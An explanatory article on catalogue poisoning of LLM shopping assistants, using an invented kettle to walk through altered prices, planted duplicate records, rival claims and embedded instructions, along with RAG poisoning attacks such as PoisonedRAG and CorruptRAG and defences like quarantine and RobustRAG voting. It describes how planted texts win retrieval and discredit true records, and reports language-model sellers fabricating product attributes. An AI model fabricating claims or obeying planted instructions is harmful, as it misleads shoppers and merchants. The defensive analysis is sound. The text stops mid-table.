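# Catalogue poisoning: how false product records mislead shopping assistants

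## How a shopping assistant answers from a product catalogue

A shopping assistant is a chat program that helps people find, compare and buy products. OpenAI offers one inside ChatGPT, and Amazon runs another in its own store. These assistants look products up in a catalogue, a database with one record per product, and a large language model turns the records into a reply. Catalogue poisoning means placing false or hostile content in that catalogue to change the assistant's answers. The assistant can then quote a wrong price or list a product as in stock when it isn't, even though all of its software works as designed.

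The example throughout is an invented product, the K-200 kettle. A customer types, "How much is the K-200 kettle and is it in stock?" The correct answer is that it costs 79 euros and is sold out.

### From the question to the reply

The shop's catalogue record for the kettle has two kinds of content. Structured fields are named values such as the price, stock count and product identifier. Free text is prose in the record or attached to it, such as a description or a customer's review. For example, OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the specification for merchants who send their catalogues to ChatGPT, requires nine basic fields per item, including an identifier, title, description, price and availability status. The price must be an amount with a currency code. Availability takes one of five values (in stock, out of stock, pre-order, backorder or unknown), while the description is plain text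 that may run to several thousand characters. Research catalogues are similar. In *RealWorldShop*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on 3.28 million products from a large online store. Each record holds a title, price, attributes, category labels, description and delivery information.

Retrieval is the step that selects records and puts them into the model's input. The software can do this in several ways, and many shops combine them.

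Lookup by product identifier is the most exact method, returning either the one record with that identifier or nothing. It works well when the customer is already on the kettle's page, or when an earlier step has matched the name to an identifier. Few customers type identifiers, though. Keyword search compares the words in the question with the words in the records. "K-200" is a rare string, so a keyword search will easily find the kettle, along with any other record that mentions the K-200.

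The remaining method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for the customer's question and picks the records whose embeddings are closest to it. This finds the K-200 for a customer who asks for "something quick for boiling water" without naming it. It is less precise at telling a K-200 from a K-210, because their descriptions may be nearly identical.

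Kapetanović, Đuričić and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Recommendation over Live E-Commerce Catalogues with Self-Refreshing Retrieval*, describe a working WhatsApp shopping assistant of this sort. Their software downloads the merchant's product file, strips out the web formatting, puts prices into a common format and reduces availability to a yes or a no. It then stores each record with its embedding. When a customer writes, a language model classifies the message. If the customer wants a recommendation, the software searches by embedding, drops candidates whose field values do not fit, and can reorder the rest with another model before it picks a varied selection. It uses the identifier separately, to link each product to its earlier version when a new file arrives.

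Retrieval of this kind mostly works for a question as specific as the one about the K-200. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers and compared ways for an assistant to search them. They scored each answer with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the assistant misses right products or returns wrong ones. Three designs that relied on embedding search scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on requests for a clearly specified product, compared with 0.77 for an assistant that clicked through the shops' ordinary web pages. On vague requests, the same three designs scored between 0.59 and 0.66. So an assistant asked about the K-200 by name will probably retrieve the K-200's record, and the accuracy of its answer will depend on that record.

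The software then adds the selected records to the model's input, along with the customer's question and the shop operator's instructions. The model receives all of this as text and uses it to reply that the K-200 costs 79 euros and is out of stock, without anyone checking the shelf.

### What grounding is for

A grounded assistant is one whose operator has told it to answer from retrieved records rather than from what the model learned in training. Operators do this mainly because shop facts go out of date quickly. Google's *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* puts the company's product database at over 50 billion listings, with more than 2 billion refreshed every hour, and Google (2026) gave the same hourly figure in April. That is about one listing in twenty-five per hour. Not every refresh changes a price, but a model that finished training months ago cannot have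 learned the prices that have changed since.

Keeping product information current is hard even with retrieval. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major engineering difficulty for shopping assistants, particularly for prices and availability. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* generally recommends that merchants send their whole catalogue once a day and updates throughout the day. If a product is missing from the daily file, OpenAI keeps the last record it processed for up to 14 days, so that a late or missing file does not remove a shop from the listings. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* warns buyers that merchants' price changes may take some time to appear, and asks them to confirm the final price and availability with the merchant. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) gives a similar warning about a tool that reads retailers' pages directly.

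Operators ground an assistant partly through its architecture and partly through written instructions. Amazon, for example, says that its assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text. The prompt in *Shopping Companion* (2026) forbids the model to recommend any product from its own knowledge, and every product identifier in the answer has to come from the search tool. A prompt in *CARA* (2026) is stricter and allows only the supplied product records as a source of product facts, though the researchers used it to write reference answers for a dataset, not to run a shop. Yang and colleagues add mechanical checks that block claims about a particular item when the catalogue does not support them.

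Relying on the catalogue instead of training data protects customers from outdated prices, but it also removes the model's means of detecting an incorrect record.

Catching a false value requires something to compare it with. A shop worker who sees the K-200 listed at 19 euros may remember that it cost 79 last week, and go and ask. A language model could in principle use its training in the same way, but the operator has told it not to, because a real sale would also produce a record that contradicts the old price. An assistant that preferred its remembered price of 79 euros would misquote genuine price cuts, which is the error grounding was meant to prevent. False and true updates look alike to the model, and a grounded assistant is supposed to accept both.

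Some experimental evidence supports the idea that prior knowledge protects a model. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced the real brand in real search results with an invented one and counted how often twelve language models recommended it. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 22.8% of cases for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Luo and Chen found that models resisted in categories whose real brands they reliably knew. Their test concerned brand names on web pages, so applying the result to catalogue prices is an inference. It seems a safe one, because a model is unlikely to have reliable knowledge of details that change as often as a particular kettle's price or stock.

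An assistant can still judge to some extent whether a record is plausible. A price of 19 euros may look odd beside ten similar kettles at 70 or 80. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, models sometimes remarked on such a gap but often bought the item anyway. A false stock figure almost never looks odd, because zero kettles and forty kettles are both ordinary.

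### The K-200 record and four ways to corrupt it

The table shows the true record and four corruptions of the catalogue. Each corruption is separate, and the rest of the catalogue stays correct.

| Case | What the catalogue contains | What the customer may hear |
|---|---|---|
| True record | Price 79 euros, stock 0 | 79 euros, out of stock |
| (a) Altered price | The K-200's own price field reads 19 euros | 19 euros, out of stock |
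| (b) Planted duplicate | A second K-200 record shows 40 in stock | 79 euros, in stock |
| (c) Rival's claim | A rival product's description says that the K-200 is discontinued | The K-200 is no longer on sale |
| (d) Embedded order | A product description contains an order to the assistant | Whatever the order calls for |

The simplest altered record is a genuine record in which only the price is false. Nothing about it looks strange, because 19 euros is a valid amount in a valid currency. The effect depends on the system of record, the database that decides what a customer is charged or whether an item can ship. Under OpenAI's checkout rules, the merchant's own systems make that decision. If those systems hold the true price, the assistant quotes the customer 19 euros, but the checkout shows 79. If they read the same altered field, the shop sells the kettle at a loss.

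In the duplicate case, the attacker leaves the K-200's original record unchanged and adds a false one. The model may then receive both records, the original showing a stock of 0 and the false one showing 40. Its reply depends on which records retrieval selected and how the model handles any conflict between them. A customer who believes the false figure may order a kettle that is out of stock.

The rival's claim is a sentence in another seller's free text, about a product that seller should not be describing. It does not alter any field of any K-200 record. The true stock figure of 0 makes the claim more credible, because we would expect a discontinued kettle to be out of stock.

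The embedded order differs in kind because it is a sentence in a product description that its author hopes the model will follow as an instruction. The model might do so because it receives records and instructions as one body of text. The order need not contain any false statement about the K-200.

### What separates catalogue poisoning from neighbouring problems

Language models give wrong answers for different reasons, though people often group these errors under a single name, such as "hallucination" or "poisoning". The differences matter to a shop because the fault and its repair are in a different place each time.

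The most familiar of these problems is that the model invents a figure even though the catalogue has the right one or none at all. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* describes a test by BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services for visibility in AI search. The company asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity for the prices of 136 brands whose websites showed none, and 78.5% of the responses still stated a price. Some of those figures came from comparison sites and other outside pages, so the share of pure invention is lower, and the company ran the test only once. A grounding check, which tests whether the records support each claim in an answer, can catch an invented price because it isn't in the records. But the check can pass a poisoned price, such as the K-200's 19 euros, because the answer matches the altered record.

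Catalogue poisoning leaves the assistant's model unchanged. Once the shop corrects the K-200's price field and the correction reaches the assistant's copy of the catalogue, the assistant's next answer about the price is right. Training data poisoning happens earlier, before the assistant goes into service. An attacker who gets false or loaded text into a model's training data can change how the model behaves in every shop that uses it, and a shop cannot undo that by editing its catalogue.

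Prompt injection is text placed in data that the model follows as an instruction. It overlaps with catalogue poisoning, and the embedded instruction is an example of both. The altered price, the duplicate and the rival's claim contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands in product text would miss them.

Luo and Chen also distinguish between writing to a private document store and publishing on the open web in the hope that a search engine will pick up the page. Catalogues fall somewhere between the two. Outsiders cannot write to them freely, but every seller on a marketplace can fill in a fixed set of fields. This is one of several ways false records get in.

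An honest mistake, such as a clerk typing 19 instead of 79, is not catalogue poisoning, because nobody made it in order to change an answer. The customer still hears 19 euros, and a defence that compares the price with a second source works equally well against mistakes and poisoning.

### When a false record changes an answer

False content in a catalogue does harm only if it reaches the model's input and is relevant to the customer's question.

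Luo and Chen's controls illustrate that false information must reach a model's input to affect its answer. When models received unaltered search results, none of their 275 answers mentioned the invented brands. Position in the input also mattered. A single altered page at the top of the results fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, while the same page anywhere from second to tenth place fooled models in only 1 to 4%.

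An altered record inherits the genuine record's place in the search results. In the system that Kapetanović and colleagues built, the software recomputes an embedding only when a product's name, description, brand or category changes. A new price changes the record but not its embedding, so an embedding search ranks the K-200 at 19 euros exactly where it ranked the K-200 at 79. A customer's price limit may even help the false record, since a kettle at 19 euros passes a filter for "under 30 euros" that the true record would fail. The planted duplicate has to compete for its place, but stock filters can help it, since a system that shows only available products will discard the genuine record, with its stock of 0, and keep the false one.

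A false product detail affects the assistant's reply only if the reply depends on it. A customer who asks whether the K-200 switches itself off will get a correct answer even with the false price of 19 euros in the model's input. Likewise, the duplicate record's stock figure of 40 kettles doesn't affect an answer about price alone, as long as both records give 79 euros. A poisoner who wants to mislead customers about stock has to write something about stock in a record that will be retrieved for questions about stock. The embedded instruction is less limited, because it can be written to apply whatever the customer asks.

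## How false records enter the catalogue

Many people and programs can add to or change a shop's catalogue. The merchant's staff can change anything in it, while a customer who leaves a review can only add text. Marketplace sellers, companies that supply product data, people who publish outside web pages, and programs that fill in missing details can change more than a reviewer but less than the staff. What each can change determines which of the four K-200 corruptions they can cause.

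A false value may come from an attack, commercial exaggeration or error. If the stock field for the K-200 kettle reads 40 while the shelf is empty, a fraudster may have entered the number, a seller may be counting kettles that are still on a ship, or last night's stock update may have failed. The assistant receives the same "40" in each case and cannot tell which of these happened. The cause still matters to the shop because, unlike a clerk who mistypes a price, an attacker who learns how a check works will write false records that pass it.

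### The merchant's staff and software

Employees with editing rights can change any field in any record, and so can the software that moves data between the shop's systems. An insider or someone with a stolen password could directly set the K-200's price to 19 euros.

Wrong prices often appear without an attacker, though. In October 2026 The News International reported two vendor studies of the prices that chatbots quote. Product.ai checked 913 price answers and found that 85% matched the current listed price. The median error among the wrong answers was $300, which suggests that the products were expensive or that the chatbots confused one product with another, more than that the prices were a few days out of date.

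BeSeenByAI, the other vendor, checked 1,101 merchant pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader. About six in ten of those omissions were accidental. The company also checked by hand 38 cases in which assistants had seemed to disagree about a price. Ten involved a wrong price for the right company, and six involved a different business with the same name. Another seventeen compared different plans or billing periods, so the prices may all have been correct. BeSeenByAI has an interest in making the problem look large, but by its own count, fewer than half of the flagged cases involved a wrong price.

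A product can be listed at two different prices without either being false. MediaPost reports that Productrise, another vendor, compared Google's AI Mode with ordinary Google search. When the same product appeared in both, the prices differed 38.1% of the time. Productrise attributed the differences to the way Google ranks offers, and one extreme case came from matching a used item with a new one.

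### Marketplace sellers and their agents

An outside seller on a marketplace can create records and fill in their fields and free text, but normally cannot edit anyone else's records. This access is enough to add a duplicate record for the K-200, claim that a rival's kettle is discontinued, or put an instruction to the shopping assistant in a description. Exaggeration is probably more common, and sellers can now use a language model to write the exaggerated claims.

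Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built simulated marketplaces from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each merchant was a language model that received some of a product's true attributes, saw its rivals' listings and wrote its own. The researchers checked every attribute the models added against the product's full record. Although the models were told to be honest, they fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added under competitive pressure. Rewording the instruction did not reliably help. Only a warning that spelled out the loss of reputation made a large difference, and it did so in just two of the four models.

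These figures come from a crowded market in which rivals sell nearly the same thing. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant had a distinctive product. The count may also be somewhat high, because a true attribute missing from the brand's record would count as invented. The models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are no longer current. Still, merchants had an incentive to fabricate, because when language-model buyers chose between an honest listing and one padded with invented features, every model picked the padded one in about 80% of cases or more.

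In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a milder instruction. Their seller agents offered software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram, so the researchers could run each tool and see what it returned. Ten tools competed on each platform. Each agent saw a real sample of its own tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration.

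The 20 markets combined five seller models, two buyer agents and the two platforms, and sellers could rewrite their descriptions before each of nineteen rounds. In every market, the descriptions ended up claiming more than the originals, but how much more depended heavily on the seller model. On the Amazon platform, the vendors' original descriptions averaged 0.5 claims that the tool's own sample output contradicted. Four of the five seller models ended at 0.8 or below, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 4.7. With Gemini as the seller, the share of questions for which buyers picked a tool that could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, roughly the same as choosing at random. With the other four models, that share never ended more than seven points below its starting level. One added sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools return made Gemini's exaggeration mild as well.

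The buyers in that experiment saw only descriptions of up to 300 characters. A shopping assistant also receives structured fields, so the damage in a shop might be smaller. On a marketplace, however, the seller usually fills in those fields too.

A marketplace cannot test every kettle, and Yang and colleagues therefore propose a penalty based on complaints. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, and *D* is the seller's complaint rate. In each round the platform lowers the reputation by

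*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*c* sets the overall strength of the penalty. The platform forgives a complaint rate of *τ*, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. *λ* makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, whose claims buyers examine less closely. With the paper's values, *τ* = 0.075 and *λ* = 3.6, a seller with a complaint rate of 5% loses nothing. At 17.5%, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c* and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28*c*.

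In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. But the penalty alone barely changed what the merchant models wrote. They fabricated much less only when the software also reminded them, after a drop in reputation, to reconsider what might have caused it. The method also depends on misled customers complaining noticeably more often than satisfied ones, and it starts to work only after some customers have bought the wrong product.

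### Data suppliers and copied listings

Some companies supply product records to many shops. They can set any field a shop imports from them, and a wrong value in their file reaches every shop that uses it. A platform can also build records by copying merchants' websites.

Amazon did this for "Buy For Me", a trial feature that it says lets customers buy from other brands' sites inside its app. In Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026), Angie Chua, who runs a stationery brand and had always avoided Amazon, says she found her catalogue there in late December 2025. She noticed because of unusual orders, many for products that she no longer sold or that were out of stock. She cancelled and refunded several. One of her vinyl stickers appeared with a photo of trousers, which she has never sold. Another merchant found 4,000 of her own products on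 Amazon.

Other outlets reported similar errors. Retail Gazette's *Amazon accused of listing goods from other websites without consent* cites a Financial Times report that two independent retailers received orders for items that were out of stock or that Amazon had mispriced and mislabelled. In Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026), another stationery seller describes customer complaints about mismatched listings.

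Nobody seems to have attacked the catalogue or exaggerated anything here. Amazon told merchants that it takes product information from their sites, refreshes it regularly, and may modify it for display. According to GeekWire, Amazon's system also checks the brand's website to confirm stock and price. The orders for sold-out products suggest that this check sometimes failed or read a page that was wrong. Amazon said in November that the feature covered more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000, and the handful of complaints are too few to estimate how often this happened.

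### Reviewers and outside pages

A reviewer can add free text and usually a star rating, but cannot change the K-200's price or stock field. The reviewer can still write that the kettle is discontinued, or include instructions to the assistant, and retrieval may return the review along with the product record.

If a shopping assistant reads the web, someone can feed it content without access to the retailer's catalogue, because the retailer doesn't control who writes outside pages. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes an example from the security company Rein Security. A major retailer's assistant had a comparison feature that fetched content from other websites. Rein's researchers say they used it to bring in a page containing instructions, and that this was the first step towards running their own code on the retailer's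 systems. They reported the problem on 13 March 2026 and say that the retailer had not fixed it by 16 July. This is a vendor's account, and outsiders cannot easily check it because Rein withheld the retailer's name.

### Programs that fill in missing attributes

Many records lack details that customers ask about, such as a kettle's capacity. Programs can find these details and add them to the catalogue. *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, which the delivery company DoorDash has run on 31 million products.

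TRACE first looks up which attributes matter for the product's category. A language model then searches the seller's catalogue data, records from data suppliers and the product images. If these do not settle a value, it searches the web, and it should discard any page about a different product or version. For each attribute it either proposes a value, with its evidence and a confidence score, or gives none. A second model examines the proposal and returns one of four verdicts. The software then applies this rule:

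- Block the value if the confidence score is below a set threshold or the verdict is "fail".
- Otherwise, send the value to a person for review if the verdict is "uncertain".
- Otherwise, write the value to the catalogue. The verdict in this case is "pass" or "unverified".

Suppose the K-200's record has no capacity field, and the confidence score is above the threshold.

| What the models find | Verdict | Action |
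|---|---|---|
| The shop's own description gives 1.7 litres | Pass | Write |
| A web page gives 1.7 litres, but the manufacturer's K-200 page gives 1.2 | Fail | Block |
| A web page gives 1.7 litres, and the second model finds only pages about similar kettles | Unverified | Write |
| Sources that clearly describe the K-200 disagree | Uncertain | Human review |

The first row is where TRACE is vulnerable to poisoning, because TRACE ranks the shop's catalogue above every other source and uses the web only to fill gaps in it. If the description falsely gave 2.5 litres, the second model would accept that value without searching further.

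The third row is a compromise. An earlier version had only "pass" and "fail", and in 87.8% of its disagreements with human reviewers, the second model had rejected a correct value. Kumar and colleagues therefore split the rejections and let unverified values through. That seems reasonable for a kettle's colour. For allergens, where they warn of serious consequences, a shop would do better to send unverified values to a person. The design makes this easy because the rule for which values get written is separate from the verdicts.

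Human reviewers checked about 1,865 of the first model's proposed values for groceries and alcohol and found 98.2% correct, which leaves about 34 errors. For electronics and home improvement, nobody labelled the full set by hand. The second model returned "pass" or "unverified" for 97.4% of the proposed values, but both models came from the same family and may miss the same errors. In a five-week test with shoppers, adding the details to product pages reduced the rate of missing or incorrect items by a relative 1.08%. Filling gaps automatically can therefore make a catalogue more useful overall even though it introduces some errors, but the test did not measure how much the second model contributed.

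### Controls at the point of entry

A shop can also check each change before accepting it and keep a way to undo it. The table shows how the common controls would affect the four corruptions.

| Control | (a) Altered price | (b) Planted duplicate | (c) Rival's claim | (d) Embedded order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions per field | Stop outsiders, but not staff or stolen accounts | Stop it if only the merchant may create K-200 records | No effect | No effect |
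| Type and range checks | Accept 19 euros | Catch a reused identifier only | No effect | No effect |
| Quarantine of sudden changes | Holds the price for review | Works only if it covers new records | Works only if it covers text | Works only if it covers text |
| TRACE's rule | Passes a value that the catalogue supports | Passes it, because the duplicate supports itself | Should keep it out of the K-200's fields, but leaves the text | Leaves the text |
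| Change log and rollback | Restore 79 euros after discovery | Remove the record after discovery | Restore the old text after discovery | Restore the old text after discovery |

Permission to write to the catalogue works best when it is narrow. A data supplier might be allowed to write a kettle's dimensions but not its price, which only the merchant's pricing software could change. Narrow permissions do little about free text, because a seller has to be able to describe its own products, and checking whether the description also makes claims about somebody else's kettle requires reading it.

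Type and range checks catch many accidents, such as a price with no currency or a stock count of minus three, but they are weak against a careful attacker. A range wide enough for both cheap and expensive kettles will accept a false price of 19 euros. Checking that no two records share an identifier helps catch duplicates, but an attacker can avoid this check by inventing a new identifier.

Quarantine means holding a change until a person or another check approves it. The simplest version compares the new value with the old one. A fall from 79 to 19 euros is a cut of 76%, so a shop that holds every change above 50% would catch it. The News International mentions expected discounts of up to 30% during Cyber Week, and those would go through. But an attacker who knows the threshold can lower the price in steps. Even with a limit of 20% per day, seven daily cuts would bring the price below 19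 euros. Quarantine is also little help against false stock figures, because a jump from 0 to 40 looks like an ordinary delivery.

Controls of this kind also harm honest sellers. Amazon can withdraw the Buy Box, the main purchase button on a product page, from a seller whose price it considers too high. Fortune reported that a home furnishings company lost the button on many listings after raising prices by about 20% to cover new US tariffs. The company owned the brand and was its only seller on Amazon. In a follow-up, Fortune found that the button had returned for most of the products at the same higher prices, and that Amazon had given no reason.

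A change log records who changed which value, when, and from what source. It doesn't prevent false entries, but a shop that finds one false price can use the log to find and reverse everything else the same account or program wrote. The reversal has to reach every copy. Modern Retail reported that Chua still found incomplete listings with jumbled titles and descriptions after Amazon told her it had taken her listings down. Restoring an old price or description is usually safe, but last week's stock count may no longer be correct, so the shop has to get a current figure from its warehouse.

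## How a planted record is retrieved, and when voting among records helps

A lookup by product identifier always returns that product's record, even if it has been altered. If someone has changed the K-200's price to 19 euros, every K-200 lookup gives the model the false price, because it retrieves no other record.

A planted duplicate is at a disadvantage because it has its own identifier, so a lookup by the genuine K-200's identifier never returns it. It can reach the model only through a search, where it has to outrank other records. The assistant may use that search to match the name "K-200" to an identifier. If the duplicate ranks first, the lookup then fetches only the duplicate.

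*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls these two cases passage modification and passage injection. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) Most of the research concerns injection.

### How a similarity search ranks the duplicate

An embedding search gives every record a score for how close its embedding is to that of the question. A common measure is cosine similarity:

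*S*(*q*, *t*) = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| × |*t*|)

Here *q* is the question's embedding and *t* is the record's. The dot product *q* · *t* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length |*q*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *q*, and |*t*| is calculated the same way. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If *q* = (3, 4) and *t* = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The highest possible score is 1. The software passes the *k* records with the highest scores to the model.

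The table uses invented scores to show how this might work for the question "How much is the K-200 kettle and is it in stock?" when *k* is 5.

| Rank | Record | Score | K-200 stock figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted K-200 duplicate | 0.93 | 40 |
| 2 | Genuine K-200 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 3 | K-210 kettle | 0.86 | None |
| 4 | Replacement lid for the K-200 | 0.81 | None |
| 5 | Descaler for the K-200 | 0.78 | None |
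| 6 (not retrieved) | K-180 kettle | 0.76 | None |

The duplicate only had to beat the K-180, which would otherwise have come fifth with a score of 0.76. This is easy for an attacker who can see the genuine listing, because a copy of its title and description will have almost the same embedding. First place can still help the attacker. In Luo and Chen's test with web pages, a single altered page did far more damage at the top of the results than lower down.

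### Poisoning a database of millions of texts

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were by their own account the first to attack this kind of system by planting false knowledge in its database. Their attacker picks *M* questions and a false answer for each. For the kettle, the question might be "Is the K-200 in stock?" and the chosen answer "yes". The attacker can add *N* texts per question but doesn't know what else is in the database or which model writes the answers. The goal is to find the set of planted texts *Γ* that maximises

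(1/*M*) × Σ 1[*A*(*Qᵢ*, top *k* of *D* ∪ *Γ*) = *Rᵢ*]

*D* is the original database, and *D* ∪ *Γ* is the database with the planted texts added. *A* is the model's answer to question *Qᵢ* based on the *k* highest-scoring texts, and *Rᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. Each bracket equals 1 if the model's answer matches the attacker's and 0 otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate, the share of questions for which the model gives the attacker's answer.

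Solving this exactly would require access to the model, so Zou and colleagues use a shortcut, building each planted text from two parts. The first part gets the text retrieved. It is a copy of the target question, since no other text would be closer to that question. An attacker who knows the embedding model can instead adjust its wording to raise the score. The second part shapes the answer. A language model writes it as a short passage that supports the false answer, and rewrites it if a model that sees only this passage still answers correctly.

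The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three public datasets, whose databases hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. With five planted texts per question and Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded in 97%, 99% and 91% of cases. On the first dataset, Natural Questions, it succeeded in 3% of cases when the planted texts contained only the retrieval part and in 69% when they contained only the answer part.

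These figures look more alarming than they are because the database is so large. The system retrieved only five texts per question, and on Natural Questions about 96% of them were planted, so the model saw almost no genuine text. When the researchers placed one planted text among five, the success rate was 48%, which is still high for a single false text but about half the headline figure.

A catalogue makes the attacker's work easier in one respect, because a planted K-200 record has to contain the words "K-200" and "kettle" anyway. It will rank well without a question pasted onto the front, so a filter that checks for pasted questions would miss it.

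Zou and colleagues also tried defences that act during retrieval:

- Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.
- Deleting identical texts had no effect, because the language model had worded each planted text differently.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five, so that honest ones outnumbered the five planted ones, still left a success rate of 41% on the second dataset, HotpotQA.

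Deleting identical records would not remove the K-200 duplicate either, because its stock figure differs from the original's. A shop could merge records that share a name and manufacturer, but it would then have to decide which stock figure to keep, 0 or 40.

### Attacks that need only one text

Five planted texts per question is a lot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 ordinary questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five. An attacker who plants five will usually outnumber the relevant texts, but needs more resources and runs a higher risk of discovery.

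The CorruptRAG attack plants one text per question. The text presents the true answer as outdated and the false answer as the latest information. The attacker has to know the true answer, which is easy when the shop displays it. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, this single text succeeded in 84% to 98% of cases, compared with 52% to 83% for a single text made by an earlier method.

Correct evidence weakened CorruptRAG less than it weakened the earlier attack. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the correct evidence in the model's input, the earlier attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. A planted text that gives reasons to reject the other texts can apparently still mislead the model when several of them are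 correct.

The same trick works particularly well on stock figures. A note such as "Sold out last week, now back in stock" is normal in a shop, and it makes the genuine record's stock count of 0 look outdated. Comparing dates may not help, because a duplicate planted today is newer than the genuine record.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by planting a short story in which people used to accept the true answer, invented events overturned it, and several supposed authorities now agree on the false one. The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases and matched or beat the best earlier single-text attack in every comparison, by up to 11 percentage points. But the conditions were easy for an attacker. For two of the three datasets, the database held at most 200 genuine passages. The third held about 9,000 and had the lowest success rate, 61% to 63%, though its questions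 also differed.

Some systems extract facts from documents and link them into a graph before they search. *KEPo* (2026) reports that a forged history of how a fact changed also misleads these systems, because models tend to favour the planted version when the evidence conflicts.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to current assistants. Zou and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier, the newest models Zhang and colleagues attacked were from the GPT-4o family, and Lu and colleagues used small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their success rates show that one text can be enough for an attack to succeed, but they are poor estimates for the much larger models of 2026.

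### Rewriting a description to change its rank

A seller can also try to raise a product's ranking by rewording its existing record. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues tested this on film recommendations in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), using MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. Their software computes an embedding for each film's description and retrieves the 50 films closest to a user's tastes. A language model then picks and orders the final 20.

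To attack the system, the researchers had a language model rewrite the descriptions of selected films. The model could change no more than about 10% of the text and had to keep the meaning close to the original. It could add emotional words, borrow phrases from other films' descriptions, or both. The aim was to make little-known films rank higher and popular ones lower.

The table gives the average position of the little-known films at the retrieval stage. A lower number is better for the attacker. One version of the system used embeddings from OpenAI, and the other used Sentence Transformers, a family of openly available embedding models.

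| Description | OpenAI | Sentence Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 21.0 |
| Emotional words | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Borrowed phrases | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| Both | 25.2 | 32.2 |

Every rewrite moved the films up with OpenAI's embeddings, as the attacker wanted, but down with Sentence Transformers. The final lists followed a similar pattern. Counting both stages, promotion worked in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI's embeddings and in one of nine with Sentence Transformers. Attempts to push popular films down worked in only two of 18. These figures support the paper's conclusion that small edits can promote a film, but only with OpenAI's embeddings, and they don't support its conclusion that such edits can also demote one.

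*A Resource for Studying Textual Poisoning Attacks against Embedding-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) is a fuller version of the work. It adds embeddings from Llama 3 and a fourth kind of edit, which inserts a fixed phrase. It covers 120 users and allows edits of 10% or 40%. Llama 3 was the easiest target, and all four kinds of edit moved little-known films up at the retrieval stage, from an average position of 25.3 to between 20.5 and 21.9. With OpenAI's embeddings, only one of the four improved the average position, although three made the films appear more often. Overall recommendation quality hardly suffered, so an operator who monitors only that would probably miss the attack.

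A seller who rewords a description can therefore change a product's rank, but can't be sure whether it will rise or fall without knowing the embedding model. The test also matched films to users' tastes, not to typed questions. A rival who wants the false claim about the K-200 to reach the assistant would probably do better to put the name "K-200" in the description than to add exciting adjectives.

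### Answering from each record separately

In the attacks so far, the model reads planted and genuine records together, which lets one text discredit another. Xiang and colleagues remove that possibility with a defence called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from separate groups of records and then combines the answers:

1. The software divides the retrieved records into groups that don't overlap. In the simplest case, each record is its own group.
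2. The model answers the question once per group, without seeing the other groups.
3. The software extracts keywords from each answer and counts in how many answers each keyword occurs.
4. The model writes the final reply from the most frequent keywords, without seeing the records again.

Another version combines the model's probabilities for the next word instead of keywords from finished answers. In both versions, a planted text that calls the other records outdated can't affect the answers drawn from those records, so it has only one vote, however persuasive it is.

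How many planted records can a vote withstand? Suppose that *u* genuine records contain the answer and that *m* records are planted. In the worst case, all the planted ones support the same false answer, which then gets *m* votes. The true answer gets *u* votes, assuming that the model reads each genuine record correctly. Records that don't contain the answer should abstain. The true answer wins only if

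*u* > *m*

If every genuine record among the *k* retrieved contains the answer, then *u* = *k* − *m*. The condition becomes *k* − *m* > *m*, or *m* < *k*/2. With five records, the true answer wins the vote as long as no more than two are planted.

The table shows this calculation for five records. Its last column gives the success rates that Zou and colleagues measured on Natural Questions without voting.

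| Planted records | Vote if all genuine records contain the answer | Vote if only two do | Attack success without voting |
|---|---|---|---|
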